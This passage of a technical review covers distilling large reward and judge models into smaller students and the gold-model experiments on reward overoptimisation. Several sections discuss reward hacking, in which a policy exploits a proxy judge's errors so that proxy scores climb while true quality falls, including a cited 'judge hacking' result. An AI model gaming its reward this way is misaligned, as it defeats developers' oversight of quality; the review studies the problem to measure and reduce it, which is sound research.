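| A | 30% | 60% | 10% | 4 | 3.8 |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4 | 4.2 |

Using the most likely score gives both images a 4. If every image in a GRPO group gets a 4, each one equals the group's average and the generator learns nothing from the group. The mean scores, however, differ by 0.4. The mean also captures small improvements, since moving one percentage point of probability from 3 to 4 raises it by 0.01 while the written score stays at 4. The team also trained more accurate judges with rewards based on the mean than with rewards based on the written number, using either plain GRPO or the extended method.

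### The student's loss

The student is Qwen3.5-9B, and it learns by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(p,I,d)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q_T(s \mid p,I,d,\rho_T)\,\big\|\,q_\phi(s \mid p,I,d)\big)\Big]$$

Here $q_T$ is the teacher's distribution after it has written its reasoning $\rho_T$, and $q_\phi$ is the student's. Only the teacher's distribution depends on the reasoning, so the student has to reach the same verdict in a single pass. The loss doesn't use human scores, so a developer can train the student on any image that the teacher can judge.

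The loss compares the student's whole distribution over scores with the teacher's, but the reward uses only the mean. For image A, the teacher's probabilities are 30%, 60% and 10%, which give a mean of 3.8. A student that answers 10%, 80% and 10% has a mean of 4.0 and a loss of 0.16. A student that answers 21%, 78% and 1% matches the teacher's mean exactly, but its loss is higher, at 0.18, because it almost rules out a score of 5. Matching the whole distribution may still help, for the same reason that soft labels helped in Hinton's experiments. Z-Reward's experiments don't include a student trained on the mean alone, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

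The copying can also remove some noise. The teacher's verdict depends on the reasoning it happens to write, so it might give the same image 3.8 on one attempt and 4.2 on another. If the student trains on both attempts, its loss is lowest when it predicts the average of the two distributions, which has a mean of 4.0, and it then gives that score every time.

### What the student keeps

The team tested its judges on images that several annotators had scored. Preference accuracy is the share of image pairs from the same prompt that a judge ranks in the same order as the annotators' scores. A pair is clear if the annotators' scores for the two images differ by more than half a point.

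| Judge | Writes reasoning | Preference accuracy | Accuracy on clear pairs | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, fine-tuned on human scores | no | 81.4% | 96.4% | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 27B teacher | yes | 89.6% | 98.9% | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 9B, fine-tuned on human scores | no | 74.6% | 84.0% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 9B, trained like the teacher | yes | 84.0% | 96.0% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
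| 9B student | no | 88.6% | 98.0% | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Ordinary fine-tuning left the 9B model 15 points behind the teacher. Distillation closed 94% of the gap in preference accuracy and about 90% of the gap in the two correlations. The student also beat a 9B reasoning model trained on human scores with the teacher's method, so a better source of labels helped the small model more than the ability to reason did.

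These figures measure agreement with people, and the team did not report how often the student agrees with its teacher. Given the two accuracies, the student and teacher could disagree on anywhere from 1% to 22% of pairs, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. All the measures use the mean score, so they don't test whether the spread of the distribution matches how much annotators disagree.

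The results don't isolate the value of the teacher's reasoning either. That would take a second student, trained on a 27B teacher that learned by the same method but scored without reasoning. The ordinary fine-tuned 27B model, which scored only 81.4%, doesn't reason, but it was also trained differently from the teacher. The team acknowledges that, in what it believes is a minority of cases, its supervised losses may make the teacher's score depend more on that supervision than on the reasoning it has just written.

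The saving in compute is clearer. The student is a third of the teacher's size and writes one token per judgement, while the 9B judges that reason write about 750. The total saving is less than 750-fold because every judge still has to read the prompt and the image, roughly 1,000 tokens by the team's estimate. But the delay falls a great deal, because a model reads its input in parallel and writes its output one token at a time.

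### Training an image generator against the student

The team combined the student's scores on the four dimensions into one reward and passed its gradient back through the student into an image generator. The generator's scores rose on all four dimensions over 10,000 iterations. Those scores came from the student itself, so they would also have risen if the generator had been exploiting the student's mistakes.

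A blind human comparison is better evidence. Annotators compared images from the generator before and after this training on 400 prompts, without knowing which was which. The share of prompts where they preferred the new image was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share where they preferred the old one. With no ties, the new generator would have won about 71% of comparisons and lost 29%. If 30% were ties, it would have won about 56% and lost 14%. The margin of error with 400 prompts is at most about 9 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

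The only baseline is the generator before training, so the result shows that training against the student helps, but not whether another reward model would have helped as much or whether the teacher would have helped more. The teacher can't directly replace the student, because its written reasoning blocks the gradient. A fair comparison of the two would need a method that uses only scores, such as a version of GRPO for image generators.

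*Z-Reward* also lacks an outside test set. Annotators scored its test images with the same guide they used for the training data, and according to the project page, the team can't release its code for now, for copyright reasons. A model can rank many preference pairs correctly without checking the prompt, because the better image is often also the prettier one. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave reward models one image and two captions and asked which caption was right, so that the image's beauty could not affect the answer. HPSv3, a widely used reward model, had gained 10 points on a preference benchmark over the model it started from, but on the caption tests it had fallen from 89.4% to 76.5%.

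They did not test Z-Reward, which might be less vulnerable because it scores the match to the prompt as a separate dimension and reads its score from token probabilities. In a smaller experiment, Su, Wang and colleagues found that a reward model that used the probability of the word "yes" as its score kept more of its visual understanding than one with an added scoring layer, though it ranked preference pairs 2 points less accurately.

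### Reasoning as training material

Another way to use reasoning is to make the student write it during training and drop it afterwards. *Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) does this for judging image edits. GPT-5 wrote critiques for 200,000 training examples, and one model learned both to rank edits by human preference and to write the critiques. After training, the model outputs a score in one pass without writing a critique.

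On EditReward-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences between edits, a model trained only to rank scored 79.2%. Adding neutral descriptions of the images raised this to 82.3%, and adding critiques raised it to 85.1%. Shuffling the critiques so that each one described the wrong example lowered accuracy to 68.3%, so the gain depends on the reasoning being about the right image. GPT-5, which wrote the critiques, scored 75.5% when it judged the edits itself. The model trained with its critiques probably did better because it also learned from human preferences.

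Yang and colleagues also trained an image editor by reinforcement learning against different reward models. On a 10-point editing benchmark, the editor gained 1.00 point with the full method and 0.82 with the model trained only to rank. It gained 0.45 with GPT-4.1 as the reward model, but that figure comes from another group's experiment with a slightly different starting score (6.28 against 6.42). Although the comparison is loose and GPT-4.1 did not write the critiques, the results suggest that an expensive judge is not necessarily better to train against. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on only 70.5% of the edits in EditReward-Bench.

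### RM-OPD: merging three judges into one

RM-OPD judges text and still reasons when it is used. It aims to combine judges with different skills. A good judge of maths checks each step, a good judge of code considers how the program behaves on unusual inputs, and a good judge of safety works out what the user really wants. Training for one skill can damage another. Su, Pan and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long reasoning before it answers, only on maths comparisons. Its accuracy on the maths part of RewardBench rose from 86.6% to 96.4%, but on the safety part it fell from 71.9% to 68.9%.

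The usual remedy is to run GRPO on a mixture of all the domains. The reward depends only on whether the final verdict is right, so every token of a long critique gets the same credit. Training on one domain can also still interfere with another.

RM-OPD first trains three specialists separately with GRPO, on about 25,000 comparisons each. A student then starts from the same base model as the specialists and learns by on-policy distillation, without preference labels. It reads a prompt and two responses and writes its own critique and verdict, and a specialist supplies the probability it would have given each token the student wrote. Routing picks the specialist by the domain of the prompt's source dataset, so the maths specialist supervises the maths prompts.

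The loss is the KL divergence from the specialist's token probabilities to the student's, averaged over every token of the judgement:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid z_i, j_{i,<t})\,\big\|\,q_i(\cdot \mid z_i, j_{i,<t})\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the prompt with its two responses, $j_{i,<t}$ is the part of the judgement the student has written so far, $p_\theta$ and $q_i$ are the student's and specialist's next-token probabilities, and $N$ is the total number of tokens. This is called reverse KL because the student comes first and the teacher second, the opposite of Z-Reward's order. In practice, each token of the critique gets its own training signal, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the specialist's probability to the student's. If the student gave a token 20% and the specialist would have given it 40%, the signal is +0.69 and the token becomes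 more likely. If the specialist would have given it 2%, the signal is −2.30 and the token becomes less likely.

RM-OPD reweights tokens so that maths, code and safety count equally in training. Maths judgements are much longer than the others and made up 63% of all tokens, against 22% for code and 15% for safety, so a plain average would mostly train the student on maths. With these shares, equal weighting means multiplying the maths tokens by about 0.5 and the safety tokens by about 2.3. Without reweighting, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, while maths barely changed.

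The other refinement puts written criteria in the specialist's prompt but not in the student's. The maths criteria, for example, tell the judge to solve the problem itself before comparing the responses, and the safety criteria count refusing a harmless request as a failure. The criteria shift the specialist's probabilities towards judgements that follow them, and the student learns to follow them too. This raised average accuracy by 1.7 points and lengthened the average judgement from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens.

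### Results against mixed training and the specialists

Su, Pan and colleagues ran the whole procedure starting from two 7-billion-parameter base models. The table gives average accuracy over 16 groups of test questions from eight benchmarks. The last row gives the accuracy from using each specialist only on its own domain.

| Judge | From Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | From DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
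| Base model, prompted as a judge | 66.3% | 63.1% |
| GRPO on mixed domains | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| RM-OPD | 75.4% | 76.1% |
| The three specialists | 77.4% | 75.1% |

RM-OPD beat mixed training by 4.0 and 3.3 points. The 4.0-point lead would be 2.9 points without JudgeBench, which has only 163 questions here but supplies two of the 16 equally weighted groups. RM-OPD also lost less accuracy as the number of domains grew. When safety was added to the maths and code training data, the DeepSeek-based judge's maths accuracy fell from 84.7% to 81.8% with mixed training, but only from 87.0% to 86.0% with RM-OPD.

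The student trailed the specialists by 2 points when trained from one base model and led them by 1 point when trained from the other. The hidden criteria probably explain part of that lead. In a related comparison over 12 of the groups, the DeepSeek-based student scored 79.5% and the specialists 79.1%, but the criteria were worth 1.7 points there, so the student would have fallen behind without them. The specialists had no such help in the tests, because every judge received the same neutral prompt.

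RM-OPD saves less than Z-Reward does. A developer can run one judge instead of three and doesn't have to know which domain a prompt belongs to, but the student is as large as each specialist and writes thousands of tokens per judgement. The student also compares only two responses at a time, so comparing every pair in a group of eight would take 28 judgements and, at the average length above, about 123,000 tokens per prompt.

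Su, Pan and colleagues tested RM-OPD only on judging benchmarks and did not train a policy against it. Outside its three domains, RM-OPD beat mixed training on general chat, 61.0% to 58.1%, but lost to it on one of two creative-writing tests, 65.0% to 67.7%. It also needs specialists that expose their token probabilities and share the student's vocabulary, which rules out most commercial judges. When a specialist is confidently wrong, the student will copy its error.

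### Why copying the reasoning lost in Z-Reward's test

The Z-Image team also tried on-policy distillation, in which the 9B model wrote its own reasoning and score and the 27B teacher supplied probabilities for each token. The resulting judge reached 83.1% preference accuracy, against 88.6% for the student that copied only the scores. It did no better than the 9B model that reasoned and learned from human scores without a teacher (84.0%). The team's explanation is that the teacher can only correct reasoning that the student writes, so it cannot reinforce strong reasoning that the student never produces.

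Another possible reason lies in the loss. On-policy distillation averages its signal over about 750 tokens, only one of which is the score, so the score gets a little over 0.1% of the weight, whereas copying the scores puts all the weight on it. The on-policy version also uses less information from the teacher, only the probability of the score that the student wrote. If the student writes "3" when the teacher favours "4", the student learns that "3" was a poor choice but not which score would have been better.

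The direction of the KL divergence may matter as well. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) used invented facts and an invented skill to test each separately. The facts were random lookup tables, and the skill was combining lookups in a branching order. They used reverse KL to distill teachers that knew new tables or the new order into students that did not. The students reached 79% accuracy with the new order on arrangements they had never seen, but only 13% on the new tables. Switching to the KL direction that Z-Reward uses raised recall of the new tables from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another. Reverse KL weights each error by the student's own probability, so it hardly penalises a student for overlooking an answer it considers very unlikely.

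Judging images takes knowledge, such as what a particular butterfly looks like, and a 27B model probably has more of it than a 9B model. If part of the teacher's advantage is knowledge, reverse KL would be a poor way to pass it on. But Tang and Yang did not test reward models, so this is only a plausible explanation. Z-Reward's comparison can't confirm it, because the two students differed in the KL direction, in the tokens they trained on and in whether they reasoned.

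Differences between the two models could add to the trouble. Reverse-KL distillation becomes unstable when the teacher's and student's distributions are far apart, according to *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026). The teacher's guidance also becomes less reliable as the student's text gets longer, according to *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026).

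Most of these difficulties are milder in RM-OPD. The specialists and the student start from the same 7B model, so their distributions are close. The specialists probably learned a way of checking answers more than new facts from 25,000 comparisons, and reverse KL did pass on skills of that kind in Tang and Yang's experiments. Z-Reward's result is therefore weak evidence about whether on-policy distillation is a good way to merge judges of the same size. RM-OPD's results don't show that a text judge needs its reasoning, because the experiments include no student that learned only the specialists' verdicts.

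Such a student would probably do well in some domains and badly in others. In one maths example, a response wrongly factors $r^2 + rs + s^2$ as $(r+s)^2$. The judge from mixed training preferred that response because it was shorter, while RM-OPD's judge expanded the square and found the mistake. A student that outputs one token would have to do that algebra in a single pass. On RM-Bench, the RM-OPD judge that started from the long-reasoning DeepSeek model scored 91.3% on maths, against 64.8% for the one that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On safety it was slightly worse, at 92.0% against 96.8%. The base models differ in other ways too, but these scores suggest that dropping the reasoning would reduce accuracy far more on maths than on safety, so a developer might prefer a judge that reasons only on some inputs.

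## RoboAlign-R1: a 98M-parameter student corrected by its teacher during training

During policy training, *RoboAlign-R1* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the teacher at regular intervals to score the policy's latest outputs, and retrains the student on those scores. The students in RM-Distiller and Z-Reward stay fixed once policy training starts, although the policy's outputs keep changing.

The policy is a robot video world model. Given a starting image and a sequence of robot arm movements, it predicts the resulting video, so engineers can test a plan before a real robot carries it out. The model has about 138 million parameters and generates each frame as 80 tokens, one after another, as a language model generates text, so GRPO applies to it directly. Before reinforcement learning, it learns to reproduce recorded videos. But a predicted video can match a recording closely and still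 get the important part wrong, for example if the gripper closes next to the can instead of around it.

The reinforcement-learning stage rewards videos that carry out an instruction, such as "close top drawer", and obey physics. This is a slightly odd way to train a simulator, because if a planned movement would drop a can, the video should show it falling, yet the judge would mark that video down. The problem hardly arises with recorded demonstrations, which mostly succeed, but a planner would also try out bad movements. Wu and colleagues have not yet tested whether their model improves robot control.

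### The 8B judge

The teacher scores a video out of 10: 3 points for following the instruction, 2 for completing the task, 2 for obeying physics, and 1 each for outcomes that fit the robot's actions, smoothness over time and realistic contact. It learned from 10,000 videos based on four robot datasets. About 1,450 are real recordings, which serve as full-mark examples. Another 3,550 are recordings that Wu and colleagues deliberately damaged, for example by shuffling frames or cutting off the end, and a fixed rule deducts points for each kind of damage. Video generators made the other 5,000, and trained annotators scored them.

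The judge is Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. Fine-tuning took 31 minutes on eight GPUs. The judge receives the instruction, the starting image and eight frames of the video, writes its reasoning and then gives the six scores. On 50 held-out videos, its total scores correlated at 0.89 with the annotators' totals, and it ranked 87.6% of pairs correctly. GPT-4.1 reached 0.75 and 73.8%, and the same 8B model without fine-tuning reached 0.58 and 62.4%. Half of the test videos were damaged recordings of the kind the judge had trained on, which probably gave it an advantage.

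### The student

The student is about 1.2% of the teacher's size. A pretrained image model, ViT-Base/16, encodes eight frames separately, and the student averages the results into one vector. A small text model encodes the instruction. A final small network combines the image and text encodings and outputs six scores between 0 and 1, with no written reasoning. Wu and colleagues train only the last four of the image model's twelve layers, plus the new parts.

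The teacher's score on each dimension, divided by the maximum for that dimension, is the training target. The student minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(l,v)}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\lambda_k\,\mathrm{Huber}\big(g_k(l,v)-\tilde{s}_k(l,v)\big),\qquad \mathrm{Huber}(e)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 e^2 & |e|\le 0.5\\[2pt] \tfrac12\big(|e|-\tfrac14\big) & |e|>0.5\end{cases}$$

Here $l$ is the instruction, $v$ the video, $g_k$ the student's score on dimension $k$ and $\tilde{s}_k$ the teacher's rescaled score. The weights $\lambda_k$ compensate for dimensions with noisier labels. If the teacher gives 2 points out of 3, the target is 0.67, and a student score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.014. The Huber loss grows more slowly than a squared loss once the error passes 0.5, so a badly wrong teacher label has less influence. An error of 1, the largest possible, gives a loss of 0.375 instead of 0.5.

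RM-Distiller fits the difference in score between two answers to the same question, whereas this loss fits each score by itself. Any video the teacher has scored can therefore be a training example, so new ones are easy to add later. The first training set mixes the benchmark videos with videos from world models, all scored by the teacher.

Wu and colleagues compared four versions of the student:

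| Student | Correlation with teacher | Time per video |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only, no video | 0.52 | 4 ms |
| ResNet-50 image model | 0.79 | 13 ms |
| ViT, no layers retrained | 0.84 | 18 ms |
| ViT, last four layers retrained (final version) | 0.88 | 20 ms |

The top row shows why 0.88 probably overstates how useful the student is under GRPO. A student that never receives the video still reaches 0.52, presumably because some tasks get lower scores than others. Knowing which tasks score lower doesn't help in GRPO, which compares videos made for the same instruction. The videos in a GRPO group also come from one model and differ much less than a mixture of real, damaged and generated ones. Suppose the teacher's scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points across the whole mixture but only 1 point within a group. If the student's errors are independent and equally large in both cases,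 a correlation of 0.88 on the mixture becomes about 0.60 within the group. Errors shared by all the videos in a group would cancel, so the real correlation could be higher.

Wu and colleagues don't report how well the student agrees with the teacher on each dimension. Temporal consistency would be the most interesting one, because the student averages the encodings of its eight frames and so loses their order. It gives a video of a drawer closing the same score as the same frames in reverse, which show the drawer opening. A full reversal can't occur within a GRPO group, where every video starts from the same image, but the student could still fail to penalize an object that jumps back and forth. The teacher receives the frames in order and can detect such jumps, but the student can't, even with retraining.

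### The reward

The student's six scores become a single reward:

$$R(v)=\sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k\, g_k(l,v)$$

GRPO then trains the world model on this reward, with a KL penalty that keeps it near the pretrained version. Wu and colleagues don't give the weights $w_k$, which can change how videos rank. For example, video A might follow the instruction perfectly (1.0) but be only half smooth (0.5), while video B follows it less well (0.67) but is perfectly smooth (1.0). B scores higher with equal weights, 1.67 to 1.5, but A scores higher, 3.5 to 3, if the weights are proportional to the points on the judge's scale.

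### Why the student needs refreshing

A small student can't copy the teacher everywhere, so it fits best on the kinds of output that are common in its training data. As the policy changes, other kinds become common. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses this problem for language models. A reward model fitted to the starting policy's outputs is a statistically inconsistent estimate of the one that suits a later policy, and the resulting policy gradient is inconsistent too. The paper corrects for this by retraining the reward model every few updates, with more weight on the old examples that the current policy is likely to write. This clearly beat the usual methods on summarisation and chat. Reweighting needs no new labels, but it can't supply kinds of output that are missing from the old data.

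In RoboAlign-R1, the teacher scores fresh videos from the current world model every K policy updates, and the student trains on those scores. According to the project page, *RoboAlign-R1 Distilled Multimodal Reward Alignment for Robot Video World Models*, the method adds these videos to the existing distillation set.

The earlier four-response example, in which the student badly overrated the rare response D, shows how a refresh can work. Before training, 37% of samples of 100 responses contain no D, so the error is easy to miss. After the policy trains against the faulty student, about 30 in 100 responses are D, which gives the refresh enough examples to correct the error. The teacher gives them all low scores, the student is trained on those scores, and further policy training makes D less frequent again. The interval K between refreshes has to be short enough that the policy doesn't go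 too far wrong before the next one.

Two other systems also update the reward model alongside the policy. *RLAnything* (2026) trains its reward model on the policy's own attempts at a task. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the two, and trains the reward model on pairs of responses from before and after a policy update. The reward model's accuracy fell slightly when it trained only on these new pairs, which the paper attributes to forgetting. This is a reason to keep the older videos in the training set when adding fresh ones.

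Refreshing labels is worthwhile only if the policy changes enough during training. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), language models learned to predict their own behaviour, so the labels could become outdated as training changed that behaviour. Refreshing them increased the running time by 25 to 60% and brought no gain, because the models' answers had hardly changed after about 250 steps.

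### What the student and the refresh cost

The teacher takes about 2.8 seconds to score a video on one GPU, and the student takes about 20 milliseconds. A training run with 10,000 updates of 256 videos each would need 2.56 million scores, which would take the teacher about 1,990 GPU-hours and the student about 14.

The refresh adds back some of the teacher's computation. Wu and colleagues don't report K or the number of videos in a refresh, so the table's figures are based on the assumption that each refresh rescores as many videos as one policy update uses.

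| Refresh | Videos rescored by teacher | Teacher GPU-hours | Student GPU-hours | Saving against using the teacher throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0 | 14 | 140× |
| Every 100 updates | 1% | 20 | 14 | 58× |
| Every 20 updates | 5% | 100 | 14 | 17.5× |
| Every 10 updates | 10% | 199 | 14 | 9.3× |

Even a refresh that covers only 1% of the videos takes more compute than all of the student's scoring, so the choice of K determines most of the scoring compute.

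Wu and colleagues claim a saving of "over 10×" on the scoring itself, but their own timings support a larger figure. The teacher takes 45 seconds to score a batch of 16 videos, or 12 seconds with four running in parallel, while the student takes 0.32 seconds, making it 37 to 140 times faster. A saving of 10× would be about right for the total scoring time if the teacher rescored 9% of the videos.

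The saving also depends on the length of the run. The paper's example workload is 1,000 updates with 16 videos each, or 16,000 scores, which would take the teacher about 12 GPU-hours. If the teacher has to label 10,000 benchmark videos before the student can train, labeling takes nearly 8 GPU-hours. At this size, distillation saves about a third of the teacher's compute before any refreshes, although each update still runs much faster. Faster scoring also can't save more time than scoring took, and Wu and colleagues report that their policy, a world model, takes 5.6 seconds to generate a 30-frame video, twice as long as the teacher takes to score one. Larger batches or shorter videos would change that ratio.

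### Results with and without the refresh

Wu and colleagues trained the world model once with a fixed student and once with the refresh, and had the teacher grade both. The refresh raised the total score from 8.09 to 8.52 and the task-completion score from 1.58 to 1.72. It also lowered LPIPS, a measure of how different the predicted frames look from the recorded ones, from 0.176 to 0.173, but that difference is much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.013 to 0.014.

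The 0.43-point gain is more than half the model's lead over iVideoGPT, an earlier world model of similar design and the best baseline by the judge's scores.

| Dimension | Maximum | iVideoGPT | RoboAlign-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction | 3 | 2.60 | 2.72 |
| Completing the task | 2 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| Outcomes that fit the actions | 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Smoothness over time | 1 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
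| Realistic contact | 1 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Obeying physics | 2 | 1.54 | 1.58 |
| Total | 10 | 7.74 | 8.52 |

Without the refresh, the model would have scored slightly below iVideoGPT on task completion (1.58 against 1.60). Realistic contact accounts for 0.44 of the 0.78-point lead. Vid2World, another baseline, scored 0.98 on contact but only 5.90 in total, so a high contact score is weak evidence that the rest of a video is good.

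The refresh experiment includes one run of each kind, and the reported error bars measure variation between videos, not between training runs. The refreshed student also trained on more labels. Giving a fixed student the same number of extra labels, on videos from the starting policy, would show whether the benefit comes from fresh videos or from more labels. Wu and colleagues did not report a run with a different K or one that used the teacher itself as the reward, though using the teacher looks feasible at about 12 GPU-hours for their example workload.

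RoboAlign-R1 does compare the student with pixel-level rewards such as LPIPS, which score a video by its similarity to the recording. The world model trained on the best of these scored a total of about 6.4 on the judge's scale. Oddly, the world model trained on the student's reward also had the best LPIPS, better than the one trained to optimise LPIPS, so the pixel-level runs may have been poorly tuned.

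### Grading by the judge that taught the reward

The teacher trained the student, corrected it during training and then scored the resulting world model. This is a fair test of the refresh, which is meant to keep the student close to the teacher, because the teacher's score would have been low if the world model had been exploiting the student's mistakes. But the teacher's own mistakes affect both the reward and the final score. For example, both models receive only eight frames, so in a longer video neither can penalise a brief error between those frames, and a refresh can't fix this. The teacher was also trained on annotated videos from iVideoGPT and other baselines, but not from RoboAlign-R1, so it may be better at recognising the baselines' typical flaws.

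Experiments on language models suggest how much this can matter. In *How2Everything* (2026), three models trained to write instructions gained 10 to 13 points according to the judge that supplied the reward and 7 to 11 points according to two outside judges, whose gains were 64 to 105% as large as the training judge's. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a gain of 0.039 under the training judge and 0.023 under another, but it used too few prompts to be sure of either the gain or the difference between judges. In the worst case, from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026), a judge's acceptance of held-out answers rose from 57% to 91% with no detectable gain in accuracy.

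Wu and colleagues offer two outside checks. One, which they call an external validation with other models, compares their judge with GPT-4.1 and seven other judges on 50 videos. Their judge agrees with annotators better than the others do. But none of the others scored the competing world models, so the comparison doesn't show that another judge would prefer RoboAlign-R1's videos.

The other is a small blinded study in which volunteers compared pairs of videos without knowing which model had made them.

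| Opponent | RoboAlign-R1 preferred | Tie | Opponent preferred | Opponent's score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iVideoGPT | 66.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 7.74 |
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, fine-tuned | 62.0% | 12.7% | 25.3% | 6.01 |
| RLVR-World | 59.3% | 14.0% | 26.7% | 6.54 |

People seem to prefer RoboAlign-R1's videos. All the percentages are consistent with 150 judgements per comparison. Several volunteers rated each pair, so this is weaker evidence than 150 independent judgements, but even 50 independent judgements would make the lead over each opponent unlikely to be due to chance.

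The study gives less support to the judge's ranking of the other models. The judge rates iVideoGPT well above the other two, but in the volunteers' comparisons it lost to RoboAlign-R1 by the widest margin. The differences between the three margins could be due to chance, but pixel measurements agree with the volunteers' results. On BridgeData V2, one of the robot datasets, iVideoGPT's LPIPS (lower is better) is 0.435, against 0.178 for RLVR-World and 0.175 for RoboAlign-R1. The volunteers did not compare the versions with and without the refresh, so the evidence that refreshing improves the videos comes almost entirely from the teacher's grades.

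## Gold-model experiments: how much a small reward model loses as optimisation continues

The experiments so far compare one student with another or grade a finished policy once. None tracks how the teacher's score for a policy changes while the policy keeps training against a fixed student. Another line of research has measured this change, though its aim was to find out how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before people stop preferring the results. Human raters would have had to give too many ratings, so the researchers replaced them with a large reward model, called the gold model.

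The starting policy generates pairs of responses to each prompt. The gold model scores both, and the response with the higher score counts as preferred. A smaller reward model, the proxy, trains on these preferences alone. Then either a policy trains against the proxy or the proxy picks the best of n responses, and the gold model scores the result.

This design also directly measures distillation from hard labels, with the gold model as the teacher and the proxy as the student. The gold model's preferences may not resemble people's, which is the design's weak point as evidence about human raters, but that doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to know how well a student replaces a teacher.

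### The gold score rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and they kept a tenth of these for validation. They then either optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or used best-of-n sampling. They shifted and rescaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the standard deviation was 1.

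With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The coefficient $a$ is the gain per unit of $d$ before the gain starts to erode, and $b$ sets how quickly it erodes. Both coefficients differ by method. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.6 when picking from 100 responses and 8.2 when picking from 10,000.

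The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$. In an invented example of how to read a peak, two proxies both have $a = 0.6$, with $b = 0.15$ for the weaker one and $b = 0.10$ for the stronger one.

| Responses to pick from | KL divergence | Gold gain, weaker proxy | Gold gain, stronger proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 0.60 (peak) | 0.80 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 0.45 | 0.90 (peak) |
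| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The weaker proxy's gain peaks at $0.6/0.30 = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 responses. Sampling beyond that uses more compute and produces worse responses. The stronger proxy, whose $b$ is a third lower, has a 50% higher peak gain, reached at 22,000 responses. With only 10 responses to pick from, though, the two proxies' gains differ by just 0.07, so a developer who optimises gently has little reason to pay for the stronger one.

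Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 responses. It then accurately predicted the results of a new experiment with up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite. Its peak lies at $\log d = a/b - 1$, so it is sensitive to small changes in $b$. With $a = 0.45$ and $b = 0.15$, the gain peaks at 1.11 at a KL divergence of 55. Lowering $b$ to 0.14 raises the peak to 1.28 and moves it to 84.

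The averages hide a lot of variation between prompts. One of the prompts is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water, and a 12-million-parameter proxy picked these answers:

| Responses to pick from | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
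| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy chose the right answer after 10 draws but later switched to the tornado. In the last row, the gold model itself is wrong, because it scores the pothole above the sponge. A perfect copy of the gold model would get this riddle wrong too, and gold-model experiments count such errors as successes.

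Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between proxy and gold scores to two kinds of error. The first is noise. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of each gain in proxy score is luck. When the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, a gain of 1 on the proxy brings an average gain of 0.8 on the gold model. This noise slows progress but cannot make the gold score fall. The second kind, extrapolation error, can lower it, and appears when the policy writes responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues link $a$ mostly to noise and $b$ mostly to extrapolation.

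The effect can occur without PPO or best-of-n sampling. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and it also degrades at high KL divergence, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

### What a larger student or more labels buys

Larger proxies overoptimise less. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep $a$ the same for every proxy size, while $b$ fell smoothly as proxies grew, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. Much of what a small student loses therefore shows up late in training, so a short run may not reveal the difference between a small student and a large one.

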